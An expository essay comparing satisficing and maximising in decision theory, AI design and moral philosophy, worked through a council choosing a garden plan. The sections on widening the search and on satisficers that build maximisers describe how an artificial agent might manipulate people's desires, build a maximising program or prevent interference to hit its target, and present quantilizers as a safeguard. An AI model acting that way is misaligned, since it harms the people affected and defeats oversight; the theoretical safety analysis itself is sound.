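One can represent a torn council by a range of weights instead of a single weight. Suppose Ana's weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the council prefers one plan to another only if the first scores higher at every weight in that range. The council then has no preference between X and Y. It still has none if a bench adds 0.05 to X's score, but an improvement of more than 0.2 makes it prefer X.

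Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should have objectives with gaps of this kind. The argument starts from results in population ethics by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in which several plausible principles together produce a circle:

1. Take a population of very happy people. Making them happier still, and adding others whose lives are barely worth living, does not make things worse.
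2. If enough people were added, an equal population of the same total size, in which everyone's life is only slightly better than the lives of those added, is at least as good.
3. Making everyone in that population a little happier, though their welfare is still very low, is an improvement.
4. But some very happy populations are at least as good as any population with very low welfare, and the first population may be one of these.

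The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the first, which contradicts the fourth. No objective that ranks every pair of outcomes can satisfy all four principles. Learning the objective from people's comparisons does not remove the conflict if the learned objective still ranks every pair.

Eckersley proposes treating the circle as evidence of uncertainty, and proves that at least two of its comparisons must then remain open. If only one were open, the others would form a chain that settled it by transitivity. An objective could leave the open comparisons blank, or assign probabilities to different complete rankings.

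The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the objective does not rank the options. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is often one of the options, and the objective may not rank it either. Assigning probabilities to rankings can also undermine the proposal. If the rankings score options on a common scale, an agent that maximises the expected score again has a single complete ranking, and will act on it without asking anyone.

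## Satisficing when the target cannot be reached

When an objective leaves two plans unranked, a council still has to pick one. Satisficing makes this easier because the council only has to judge whether each plan is good enough. But if it sets its standard too high, no plan meets it and the rule does not select one.

### Searching until something is good enough

In 1934 and 1935, the American social scientist Herbert Simon studied how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly and seemed to agree about their purpose, but kept arguing about how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising play. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that, according to his economics books, such managers should compare what a little more money would achieve in each use. These managers could not do so. They had no measure of the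 results, and one saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children play with adult help.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that a maximiser must attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the values consistently, and know either what each option will lead to or how likely each result is. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complicated, and he proposed the simpler rule of taking the first option that reaches the aspiration level. If an option could turn out in several ways, all its possible outcomes must be satisfactory.

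One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards any offer above 15,000 dollars as satisfactory. One objection is that the seller would surely prefer 25,000 to 16,000. Simon replies that he may never have both offers at once, because he has to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives. Extra money beyond a certain point may also matter so little to him that scoring offers as simply satisfactory or unsatisfactory is a fair approximation.

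Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a position in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

A maximiser can also use a cut-off. Suppose the woman selling her car gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 or 6,000 euros, and an offer lapses if she refuses it. On the third day she takes whatever she is offered, which averages 4,500, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower. If she waits for the second day, she has an even chance of an offer she should accept, averaging 5,500, and otherwise expects 4,500 from the third day. She can therefore expect 5,000 by waiting, and that is her cut-off on the first day. Simon proves that,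 in general, the best price to hold out for on any day is what the seller can expect to get if she does not sell that day.

This seller accepts the first offer that reaches her level, but she is maximising, which requires her to know the odds of every future offer. The economist George Stigler later built a similar theory, with second-hand cars as his example, in which people search until looking further costs as much as it brings in. Simon's satisficer lacks the information to maximise, so she starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts.

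Simon thought that aspiration levels generally rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He accepted that someone whose level adjusts like this might, in the long run, do as well as someone who maximises and takes the cost of searching into account, but the theory does not depend on this.

### One level or several

The council can set a single level for the pooled average or a separate level for each neighbour. It can even require all ten desires to be satisfied.

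| Requirement | Acceptable plans |
|---|---|
| Pooled average of at least 0.5 | X and Z |
| At least half of each person's desires | Z |
| Pooled average of at least 0.7 | none |
| Every desire satisfied | none |

Under the first requirement, the result depends on the order of the search. If the clerk opens the file on plan X first, the council builds the garden and never looks at Z. If the clerk opens Y and then Z, everyone gets half. Ana has a reason to want her plan opened first, and if Ben asks why it was, nothing in the rule justifies the order. Simon admits that when nothing outside the chooser fixes the order, his theory cannot predict which acceptable option the chooser will take.

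Simon proposed separate levels for choices in which the scores have no common measure. He had in mind a group whose members want different things, a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and an option with several possible consequences. In each case, an outcome is satisfactory only if it reaches the level set for every component. The council then does not have to decide how much of Ana's garden is worth one parking space. It can also select Z, even though no linear weighting of the neighbours' shares would make Z the single best option.

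But setting separate levels still requires judgement, as setting weights does. Raising Ana's level from 0.5 to 0.6 rules out Z, just as changing her weight can switch the result from Y to X. Each added level is also another condition a plan may fail, so a chooser with many levels is more likely to have no acceptable option.

### Lowering the level or widening the search

Simon saw little difficulty in cases where no option is satisfactory. The chooser either lowers her aspiration level until an option qualifies or looks for options she had not considered. He thought more persistent choosers rely more on looking for new options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

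Lowering the level in small steps amounts to maximising. If the council starts by requiring a pooled average of 0.7 and lowers the requirement by 0.01 at a time, the first plan to qualify is X, which has the highest average, 0.6. Z qualifies alongside X only if the council takes a bigger step, such as going straight from 0.7 to 0.5.

With separate levels, the council must also decide whose level to lower. Suppose it starts with every level at its maximum. If it lowers all three together, Z qualifies first, at one half. If it lowers only Ana's, Y qualifies once her level reaches zero. If it lowers only Ben's and Cleo's, X qualifies. Telling the council to "be more realistic" therefore doesn't settle which option to choose, because each neighbour can propose lowering someone else's level.

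Unlike a pill or a campaign, a lower level leaves Ben's desire for a workshop recorded as unsatisfied. But if the council lowers its level after each disappointment, a developer can manipulate it in a different way, by submitting two terrible plans before the mediocre one they want approved.

Widening the search can lead an agent to extreme measures. The town has ruled out a fourth plan, but an artificial agent that must reach an average of 0.7 may keep looking for other ways to reach it. One is the campaign that makes Ben stop wanting the parking space and the workshop, which raises the garden's average to 0.75. If the level were 0.5, an agent that looked at the approved plans first would stop at X or Z and never consider the campaign. Satisficing therefore protects against extreme measures only when ordinary ones can reach the level.

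### Dropping demands in order of priority

Instead of lowering a level, the council can drop some of its demands entirely. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes how a robot might do this. The robot's values are statements about how things go over time, such as "the robot never does anything dangerous", and a plan is a sequence of actions. The robot faces a "moral conflict" if no plan, however long, satisfies all its values, whether or not those values are moral.

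The definitions also separate conflicts by depth. Some arise only from the robot's starting position. Others would arise from any starting position, given what the robot's actions can do. The deepest would remain whatever its actions could do, and these correspond to logical conflicts, such as wanting both to attend a wedding and to stay away from it. The neighbours' dispute is much shallower than a logical conflict.

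A robot whose values conflict can set some aside until it can satisfy all the rest together. It should presumably set aside as few as possible. On a strict test, this means keeping as many values as it can, which is again a matter of counting. On a looser test, it means not giving up any value that it could have kept along with all the others it keeps. All three approved plans for the plot pass the looser test, because none of them satisfies every desire that another satisfies. Only X, which satisfies six of the ten desires, passes the strict test.

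Neither test deals well with values of unequal importance. If a robot can obey either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open", but not both, each choice gives up exactly one value. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort the values into ranked groups. The robot compares two plans by the top group first, and moves to the next group only if both plans satisfy exactly the same values in the top group.

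Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. Someone is in its way, and it can either ask the person to move and wait, or sound an air horn. Sounding the horn is annoying anywhere and dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot's first priority is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals of its own, to arrive and to arrive without delay, and a setting determines where these rank among its priorities.

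| Position of the robot's goals | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| After both values | ask | ask |
| Between safety and not annoying people | horn | ask |

Staff could choose the second setting for an urgent delivery. Grandi and colleagues recommend never allowing a third setting that puts the goals above safety.

If the town ranked the neighbours' desires in this way, any plan could win, depending on the order. Putting Cleo's swing first eliminates X, and the town then builds Z if the vegetable beds come second or Y if the workshop does. If Ana's pond comes first, the town builds X whatever anyone else wants. A desire in a higher group outweighs any number of desires below it, which is plausible for killing and doors but hard to defend for ponds and swings. But the method has an advantage for whoever loses, because whenever one plan ranks above another, the town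 can point to the value or group of values that decided between them.

The problem remains hard to compute even when the groups are ranked. The host with quarrelling friends could quickly check whether she could invite everyone, but a robot has to work out whether any sequence of actions would satisfy every value. Grandi and colleagues prove that this is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size and no limit on time. Checking whether a given plan can be improved on is just as hard. Comparing two given plans is easy, so a robot may be able to explain why it preferred one plan to another without knowing whether a third would have avoided the conflict.

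### As close as possible

If no plan reaches the target, choosing the one that comes closest seems natural, but this is another form of maximising because it minimises the distance from the target. The council must also first decide how to measure that distance. In the table, the target is full satisfaction, and each person's shortfall is the share of his or her desires that a plan leaves unsatisfied.

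| What the council minimises | X | Y | Z | Closest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unsatisfied desires | 4 | 6 | 5 | X |
| Sum of the three shortfalls | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Y |
| Sum of the squared shortfalls | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | Z |
| Largest single shortfall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Z |

Each of the three plans is the closest to the target on some reasonable measure. Counting unsatisfied desires favours Ana, who has the most desires. Adding up the shortfalls counts each person once, so it favours the plan that suits both Ben and Cleo. Squaring the shortfalls spreads the shortage, as it did with the gardener's hours, so it favours the plan that gives everyone something.

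Any power above about 1.58 favours plan Z, not just the square. If the council raises each shortfall to the power p, plan Y always scores 1 and Z scores 3 × 0.5ᵖ, which is below 1 whenever p is above that threshold. People often choose squares because they are easy to compute. Simon describes how he and his colleagues helped a company plan its production by assuming that all its costs were quadratic. The best decisions then followed a simple linear formula and depended only on average future sales. He said that the result was optimal only for the simplified world of the model, and at best satisfactory in the real one. That trade-off is sensible for a factory, but a council that squares its shortfalls for convenience chooses Z over Y without noticing.

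The choice of target also affects which plan the council picks, even though no plan reaches the target for everyone. Suppose the council wants each neighbour to get at least a share t, somewhere between one half and 1, and minimises the sum of the shortfalls from t. Plan Y has a total shortfall of t, all of it Ana's. Plan Z leaves each of the three neighbours t − 0.5 short, for a total of 3t − 1.5. The council therefore prefers Z if t is below 0.75 and Y if t is above 0.75. A council that sets a very ambitious target out of goodwill to everyone may leave Ana with nothing.

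Engineers face the same problem with physical constraints. A feasibility-seeking method looks for a point that satisfies many constraints at once by moving repeatedly towards each of them. Suppose one tenant wants a shared room to be at most 18 degrees and another wants it to be at least 22. A method that moves to the nearest acceptable temperature for each tenant in turn will alternate between 18 and 22 forever. If it averages the two moves instead, it settles at 20. With three tenants who want at most 18 and one who wants at least 22, all weighted equally, it settles at 19. The compromise depends on the weights, and therefore on whoever chooses them.

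Barshad and Censor (2025), in *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions*, study a large family of such averaging methods, including cases where the constraints conflict. They add small steps that reduce an objective function without trying to minimise it, and cite Simon to support this aim. The added steps often work well in practice, for example in reconstructing images, but there are known counterexamples. Barshad and Censor prove that either the steps lead to a better result, or the successive points of the methods with and without them keep getting closer together. They also give conditions that guarantee a result at least as good, but in general nobody can check these while the program is running.

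### Levels met on average

A lottery between options may meet a set of levels that no single option meets. Suppose the town has promised Ana an expected share of 0.6 and Ben and Cleo 0.4 each. No single plan provides this, since Z gives Ana only 0.5 and X and Y each give somebody nothing. But if the town chooses X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, each person's expected share is exactly what the town promised.

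The town could instead draw Z with a probability of 80 per cent and X with a probability of 20 per cent. Ana would again expect 0.6 and the others 0.4, so the two lotteries have the same expected shares, just as Z and a coin toss between X and Y do. However, only the first lottery is certain to leave somebody with nothing.

Lotteries help only when there are several levels to balance. No plan reaches a pooled average of 0.7, so no lottery can either, because a lottery's expected pooled average is never higher than that of the best plan in it. A lottery also cannot give all three neighbours an expected share of more than half, because Ana's and Ben's shares add up to 1 on every plan.

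Ben would probably not regard the promise as kept. After an unlucky draw he has neither a parking space nor a workshop, and having had a 40 per cent chance of both does not meet either need. The lottery would fail Simon's original rule, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. The promise is easier to defend if the town draws again every year, because people's actual shares will then tend towards the shares they were promised.

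An agent can also aim for an expected total over time and revise the target as it goes. Designers sometimes call such an agent aspiration-based. Suppose it must collect an expected total of 1 in pooled averages over two years. If it picks X in the first year, it needs only 0.4 in the second, which Y provides. It could also pick Z twice. Some mixture of plans can attain any total between the lowest and highest it could expect, so the agent never has to maximise as long as its target lies in that range. But if the target is 1.4, the most it can expect is 1.2. An agent that then aims for the nearest attainable total will pick X both times, as a maximiser would.

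### Learning with an unreachable level

In the examples so far, the agent knows what each option will bring. Often an agent has to find out by trying, and at first it can't tell whether its target is out of reach or it just hasn't found the right option.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a learning rule for this situation. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. It gives each option the value

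ρ × (r − S),

where ρ is the option's share of all trials so far, r is its average reward so far and S is the aspiration level. The agent then chooses the option with the highest value. If some options have exceeded the level, their values are positive, and the rule favours those that the agent has tried most. If every option has fallen short, all the values are negative, and an option that the agent has rarely tried gets a value close to zero. The agent therefore goes back to neglected options.

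Shinriki and colleagues show that the rule can also be read as a way of estimating rewards. The estimate for an option is a mixture of its observed average and the aspiration level, and the aspiration level counts more when the agent has tried the option less than the others. In effect, the agent treats neglected options as just good enough. In one of their simulations, the agent abandoned an option that gave a reward a fifth of the time, and its estimate for that option drifted back up to the aspiration level of 0.6, even though it had kept all the data.

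This optimism never ends if the level is unreachable. Suppose an agent with a level of 0.7 picks a plan for the plot every year, and the yearly rewards are the pooled averages, 0.6 for X, 0.5 for Z and 0.4 for Y. The values balance when the number of trials multiplied by the shortfall is the same for each plan. Over eleven years, the agent will use X about six times, Z three times and Y twice, and it will keep to these proportions forever. If the level is 1, the proportions become 15 to 12 to 10. A more distant target makes the agent less selective because the differences between the plans become small compared with the distance from the target.

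Shinriki and colleagues tested the rule in 1,000 simulations with eight options whose reward probabilities were drawn at random. They measured regret, the total difference between the average reward of the best option and that of the options the agent chose. When they set the level halfway between the true averages of the two best options, the rule had less regret than SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing method. With a level of 1, regret grew linearly. The first setting is rather favourable to the rule, since an agent that knew to set the level there would hardly need to explore.

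Regret is also a maximiser's measure, because it measures the shortfall from the best plan. When the agent alternates among the three plans, average satisfaction is about 0.06 a year lower than if it always chose X. But Ben and Cleo get about a third of what they want over time, instead of nothing. Whether endless exploration is a failure depends on whether anyone benefits from the variety.

To reduce regret, Shinriki and colleagues let the agent lower its level as evidence comes in. Suppose one option has succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and another in 50 per cent. The formula caps the level at 0.70 after 34 trials of the second option and at 0.615 after 100. With more trials, the cap approaches 0.60, the observed average of the better option. In the simulations with an initial level of 1, this adjustment produced less regret than SAT-UCB+. The tests covered only yes-or-no rewards with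 fixed odds, and there is no proof that the adjustment is the best possible.

When the level cannot be reached, both methods move towards maximising. The adjusted level falls to what the best-looking option provides, and SAT-UCB+ switches to a standard maximising rule whenever no option qualifies. This is reasonable if the level was only a guess about how much is available, but less so if somebody chose it because no more was needed, or because they did not trust the agent to maximise.

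An unmet target can also lead an agent to take risks. Shinriki and colleagues cite studies which found that foraging animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less than they need, and reliable ones when they expect to get enough. A bird that needs ten seeds to survive the night should choose an even chance of twelve or two over a certain eight, even though the gamble gives it fewer seeds on average. The same behaviour would be alarming in an agent if someone had set its target too high by mistake.

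### Satisficers that build maximisers

In the 2010s, researchers who worried about maximising agents considered satisficing as a safer design, but found that a satisficer might reach its aspiration level by building a maximiser and running it. Suppose an agent must keep the plot's pooled average at or above 0.5. A program that maximises the average would certainly achieve this, perhaps by persuading Ben to give up his desires. The satisficer has no reason to prefer writing this program to choosing Z, but no reason to avoid writing it either. If the program is easy to write, the agent may find this option early in its search.

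The problem is worse for an agent that maximises the probability of reaching its target level, because it can nearly always raise that probability a little, for example by checking the result again or preventing anyone from interfering.

One response was the quantilizer, which starts from a set of options with probabilities attached, such as the plans that ordinary councils tend to choose. It ranks the options by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random. If q is one tenth, it picks from the best tenth of what ordinary councils would do. Because every set has a best tenth, it always has an option to pick, even when no option reaches the target.

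Choosing at random limits a quantilizer's risk of disaster, because it never picks an option with more than 1/q times its original probability. If one in a thousand ordinary plans contains a hidden disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a plan at most one time in a hundred, even if all the disastrous plans have excellent scores. A maximiser might pick one every time. The quantilizer will also practically never build a maximiser if ordinary councils practically never do.

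The guarantee weakens as the agent makes more choices. With q at one tenth, a single action can become ten times as likely as before, but a particular pair of successive actions can become a hundred times as likely. A long plan made of small steps can therefore become far more likely than it was among ordinary councils, unless the agent draws the whole plan at once. The method also inherits any faults in ordinary behaviour. Someone still has to choose q, and that choice affects what gets built. If councils choose X, Y and Z equally often, a quantilizer that keeps the top third always builds X, while one that keeps the top two thirds builds X or Z with equal chances.

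Another response is to aim for an exact amount rather than a minimum. An agent that aims for an expected average of exactly 0.5 can't hand the task to a program that maximises the average, because the result would miss the target. But the agent would also reject a new plan that satisfied eight of the ten desires and left nobody worse off than under Z. Whether an agent should settle for enough when it could achieve more without making anyone worse off is as much a moral question as a technical one.

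### Asking for help

An agent that finds nothing acceptable can also stop and report this. A maximiser always gives an answer, and if the answer is poor, nobody learns this unless they check its score. When the council finds no acceptable plan at 0.7, the town learns that none of its three approved plans can do what the council was asked to do, which is a good reason to reconsider the rule against a fourth plan.

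Asking someone else doesn't solve the problem, because the person who answers still has to lower a level, drop a demand or choose a measure of distance. The answer would also depend on which neighbour is asked, since Ana and Ben would each lower the other's level. During the wait, the plot stays empty and satisfies none of the ten desires. Only experiments can show whether language models stop and ask when given conflicting demands.

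The agent also has to know when to give up and ask for help. The clerk has only three plans and can check them all, but a robot with many possible sequences of actions may never be able to prove that none of them works. In practice, it has to ask after a fixed amount of searching. A short limit means it will bother people with problems it could have solved, while a long one gives it more time to find the options that nobody thought to forbid.

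## Whether it is right to settle for enough

An agent that stops searching after a fixed time may miss a better plan, but searching takes time and effort and has to end somewhere. That doesn't excuse a clerk who has the files on plans X and Z open side by side and takes the one with the lower score. People who defend satisficing may mean only that taking the first adequate option saves effort, as it did for Simon at the chessboard. A maximiser can agree, because the effort saved may be worth more than what a better option would have added. But some philosophers go further and hold that a person may knowingly take less than the best even when getting the best would require nothing extra, which a maximiser has to reject.

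### Slote's examples and Pettit's reply

The philosopher Michael Slote defended the stronger claim in 1984. Hurka (2004), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, repeats one of his examples with approval. Someone has had a good lunch and is no longer hungry. She would enjoy a chocolate bar, and free ones are close by, but she seems to do nothing wrong by staying where she is. In another example, a fairy-tale hero who is granted a wish asks for a pot of gold, though he could have asked for more.

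Slote extended the idea from a person's own good to other people's. In his example, the manager of a resort hotel finds a poor family whose car has broken down outside, and offers them a free cabin. She picks the first one on her list that is in good repair and large enough, and doesn't look for the best one available. Slote thinks she has done all that benevolence requires. If that is right, a theory that judges acts by their consequences need not be as demanding as it usually is. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, notes that the maximising version makes it wrong to go to the cinema or buy a spare pair of shoes, because the time or money could do more good elsewhere.

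The hotel manager is a weak example, because she may be saving effort and doesn't know that a better cabin is empty. The snack and the wish are better tests. Philip Pettit, who replied to Slote in the same year, accepted satisficing as a way of saving effort but thought it irrational once the options are known. Suppose a seller has two offers in front of her and takes the lower one because it is good enough. The higher offer is also good enough, and there is a further reason to take it. She can explain why she took the lower offer, but not why she took it instead of the higher one.

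A defender of Slote can answer that a contented person need not treat every possible gain as a reason to act. This answer is hard to assess if we judge choices by the desires they satisfy. If the woman has no desire for chocolate, fetching some would satisfy nothing, so she is still maximising when she stays put. If she wants it even slightly, staying put leaves a desire unsatisfied, and Pettit can ask what she gets in return. Perhaps she gets nothing and is merely a little foolish, which isn't a moral failing. Settling for less is harder to excuse when the chooser gives up somebody else's good.

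### A fixed level or a share of the best

Hurka distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". On the absolute view, an outcome is good enough if it reaches a fixed level. On the comparative view, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could do, which Hurka defines as a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement available. If things are already above the fixed level, the absolute view requires nothing more, while the comparative view still requires some improvement. If the agent cannot bring things up to that level, the absolute view requires her to do everything she can.

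The plot is empty now, so its pooled average is 0 and the largest possible improvement is 0.6.

| Standard | Plans the council may choose |
|---|---|
| Absolute level of 0.5 | X and Z |
| Absolute level of 0.7 | X, as the best available |
| Absolute level of 1 (every desire satisfied) | X, as the best available |
| At least 80 per cent of the largest improvement | X and Z |

If the level is full satisfaction, which is impossible, absolute satisficing is just maximising. Only the comparative view still lets the council choose less than the best, and it always leaves the council a permissible option. However, its verdicts depend on the starting point. Starting from an empty plot, plan Z achieves 83 per cent of the possible improvement. If the town had already built Y and could replace it, Z would achieve only 50 per cent, and the council would have to choose X.

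Hurka still rejects the comparative view. If someone is in intense pain and you can relieve all of it without any sacrifice, the comparative view lets you relieve only a reasonable part, which seems unacceptable. The objection is most damaging when people are badly off, and in those cases the absolute view permits only the best option.

The council's inability to satisfy all ten desires may not be an objection to the absolute view, though, as long as the council can bring everyone to a reasonable level. In the snack example, the relevant level is contentment, which falls well short of having everything one wants. Plan Z reaches a reasonable level if that means satisfying half of each person's desires, but no plan does if it means satisfying two thirds. In that case, the council must do the most it can by some measure it has yet to choose.

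Whether a fixed level is plausible also depends on what the score measures. Hurka finds a fixed level attractive for what he calls subjective values, including pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, but not for achievement or knowledge. A Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary level of achievement with little effort, and it would be strange if his duty to develop his talents ended there.

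### Leaving out the pond

In 2006 Ben Bradley raised what has become the standard objection to satisficing as a moral theory. On the simple absolute view, an act is right if its outcome has a value of at least n or if no alternative does better. This view permits an agent to lower the value of an outcome to n for no reason, even if it would have been well above n had she done nothing.

For example, suppose the town would also accept plan X′, which is plan X without the pond. The council has ordered the full garden, and the contractor will dig the pond unless the clerk telephones to cancel it. The clerk makes the call, even though leaving out the pond saves no money and makes room for nothing else.

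| Plan | Pooled average | Ana (of 6) | Ben (of 2) | Cleo (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| X′ | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the level is 0.5, the clerk has done nothing wrong, even though X is better for Ana and worse for nobody. The comparative view doesn't help, since X′ also achieves 83 per cent of the possible improvement. Bradley discusses a version that allows an outcome to fall short of the best by a fixed margin, but that doesn't help either if the margin is 0.1.

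Plan Z has the same score as X′, but the council could defend Z because Ben and Cleo gain from what Ana gives up. A threshold on the pooled average can't distinguish the two plans, because the average reflects only how much satisfaction is missing, not why.

Requiring that each neighbour get at least half of what they want rules out both X and X′. But this rule would still allow the council to leave the pond out of plan Z, even if adding it would take nothing from Ben or Cleo, because Ana would get half of what she wants without it.

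In Tim Mulgan's version of the objection, a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Mary can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls in the way. If she shoots Bob, ten of the eleven people live, so a rule that requires 90 per cent of the possible good permits the shooting, or nearly does. A satisficer can raise the percentage until the rule forbids such killings, but the rule will then also forbid most of the ordinary lapses that satisficing was supposed to allow.

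### Forbidding needless losses

A natural fix is to apply a Pareto filter first, which removes any option if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. The filter removes plan X′ in favour of plan X, and shooting Bob in favour of the sandbag. It keeps plan Z, because moving to X would make both Ben and Cleo worse off. With a level of 0.5, the council may then choose X or Z, which seems right.

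The repair loses much of what Slote wanted, because it lets people settle for less only when the improvement would make somebody worse off. If Ana were the only neighbour, every plan short of the full garden would be a needless loss, so the council would have to maximise. A bystander who could hand the woman on the bench a chocolate bar without making anyone worse off would have to do so.

The rule is also easy to get round. Suppose Ben slightly dislikes frogs and has a desire of strength 0.1 for there to be no pond. Plan X′ is now better for Ben than plan X, so the rule no longer excludes it. Its pooled average is 5.1/10.1, or about 0.505, which is still above the level. Ana loses her pond to satisfy a preference that Ben would hardly notice. To prevent this, the rule has to specify how large a gain justifies how large a loss, which is the kind of weighing that satisficing was meant to avoid.

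### Counting what the chooser gives up

Others connect "good enough" to what the person acting would have to give up for the better option. Turri (2005) answers Mulgan this way in *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, arguing that Mary could throw the heavy bag without giving up anything of appreciable importance to her, so no other outcome is good enough.

Bradley had anticipated views that let an agent do less than the best when the best would cost her something. He thought that they no longer permit pointless harm, but do permit an agent to prevent a much better outcome for a small benefit to herself. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, tries to meet both complaints. On his final principle, an act that does not maximise is right only if it passes three tests:

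- The outcome reaches a level n.
- The outcome is at least as good as the situation before the act.
- Every better alternative either would leave the agent significantly worse off than she was before, or would not be appreciably better.

Whether an alternative is appreciably better depends partly on the effort it takes. In Rogers's example, Trent is relaxing on a bench and could walk to a stand for a candy bar. The extra pleasure is so slight compared with the effort that he may stay on the bench.

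If one satisfied desire counts as an appreciable gain, Rogers's principle forbids the clerk to cancel the pond. It also forbids the council to choose Z, because X has a higher score and the council would lose nothing by choosing it. If Ben were choosing and had never used the plot, he would have to choose X and get nothing, because X would leave him no worse off than before. If he already parked there, he would be allowed to choose Z, because X would take his space away.

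The principle also makes some generous acts wrong. *Accommodating Options* describes someone who can either go on holiday to Fiji or pay for a friend to visit Belgium. He would enjoy Fiji appreciably more than the friend would enjoy Belgium, so under the principle he does wrong if he pays for the friend's trip. Ana would be in the same position if the choice were hers and she gave up her greenhouse, beehives and pond so that her neighbours could have something. The principle also implies that a man does wrong if he tears a muscle by rushing at the gym, because he could have lifted properly and avoided the worse outcome. Most people would call him careless without thinking that he ought to feel guilty.

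The level n raises two further problems. When no option reaches it, the agent must maximise, however great the sacrifice. For example, she would have to give up her own life to save one other person whose life would go very slightly better than hers. The principle also gives no reason for setting n at one level rather than another.

### Limiting the effort instead

Chappell (2019) drops the level in *Willpower Satisficing*. He argues that people must do as much good as they can, within a limit on how much effort morality can demand. By effort he means willpower, such as it takes to get oneself to the gym, rather than the physical exertion of lifting weights. An act within the limit is permissible if no alternative within the limit does more good. An act that takes more effort than the limit is permissible if no alternative requiring the same effort or less does more good.

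The last part of the rule deals with a case of Joe Horton's. Two children are about to be crushed, and you can save one or both, but only by letting your arms be crushed. You may decline, but if you do step in, it seems plainly wrong to save one child when you could save both for the same sacrifice. Chappell's rule forbids saving only one, because saving both takes no more effort. It forbids the clerk's telephone call for the same reason.

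Chappell measures effort instead of loss because the same loss can be easy or hard to accept. Someone who has never thought of giving away a large part of her savings would find it very difficult. But if she had set up the payment while sleepwalking, and had got used to the idea in her dream, she would only have to refrain from cancelling it. The demand on her then seems smaller, even though she gives up the same amount of money.

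The ceiling is the effort a particular person would need to make, at a particular time, to act with enough concern for others to avoid blame. A selfish person has a high ceiling because she has more to overcome, and it falls if she becomes kinder. This provides a basis for the line between enough and too little, which Rogers's n lacks, but it relies on a theory of blame that Chappell takes as given.

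Chappell regards hobbies as the most serious difficulty. Anyone who trains for a marathon could have put the same willpower into something that does more good, so the rule seems to forbid the training. He replies that giving up all such projects for life would take enormous effort, even if giving up one would not. He accepts that anyone who would find it just as easy to work only for others ought to do so.

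Slater thinks the rule still permits murder. Suppose Mary can do nothing, shoot Bob, which takes five units of effort and produces 10 units of good, or push a sandbag, which takes slightly more effort and produces 10,000 units. If the situation requires no effort of her, the rule permits all three, since each does the most good possible for the effort it takes.

Chappell can answer that the ceiling on required effort isn't zero in such a case, since he wants it to vary so that nobody may do a little good when slightly more effort would do a great deal. This seems to handle the sandbag case, because a decent person would push the sandbag. But Slater can construct the same kind of case when both ways of helping take more effort than anyone could fairly demand. Raising the ceiling above both would make it wrong to do nothing and the theory very demanding again, while leaving it below both would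 permit the murder.

If the only limit on what morality requires is the effort it takes, the council must still maximise. Signing for X takes the clerk no more willpower than signing for Z, so the clerk must sign for X. Turri, Rogers and Chappell allow less than the best in order to spare the person who acts, whereas the case for plan Z rests on what Ben and Cleo would get. Anyone who thinks the council may choose Z therefore needs a different argument, perhaps that the pooled average is the wrong measure of how good a plan is.

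Chappell also thinks maximising and satisficing can be compatible. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (2019), he argues that people have most reason to maximise but are obliged only to satisfice. He could therefore accept Pettit's point about the two offers, since a person can have more reason to take the better offer without being obliged to take it.

### Choosing what nothing beats

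The council might have another defence of plan Z. If it is torn between X and Z, as Sartre's student was between going to war and staying with his mother, there is no best plan, so reason can't require the council to pick one. Reason can at most require it to pick a plan that no other plan beats.

This standard gives the right answers about the pond. It rules out X′, because plan X is better for Ana and the same for everyone else. If the council can't rank X, Y and Z against each other, any of them will do. The council doesn't need to set a level, and its standard can't turn out to be too high for any plan to meet. Among finitely many plans, there is always at least one that no other plan is better than, as long as "better than" doesn't form a cycle.

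This is probably not satisficing. A satisficer with a level of 0.5 accepts X′ and rejects Y, which scores 0.4, whereas a council that wants an unbeaten plan accepts Y and rejects X′. The economist Amartya Sen calls choosing an unbeaten option "maximising", and keeps the word "optimising" for choosing an option that is at least as good as all the others. By his definition, a council that chooses an unbeaten plan is a maximiser even if it can't compare the plans.

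Tucker (2017) makes a related distinction between two women who both take less than the best. Suzy has what she wants and doesn't care about getting more. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes turns down the better option because it would mean giving up something else she cares about or violating somebody's rights. Tucker calls only Suzy a satisficer. A council that chooses Z for Ben's and Cleo's sake looks more like Mary. The agents whom Rogers and Chappell excuse also look more like Mary, which suggests that the most defensible versions of satisficing retain little of Slote's original idea.

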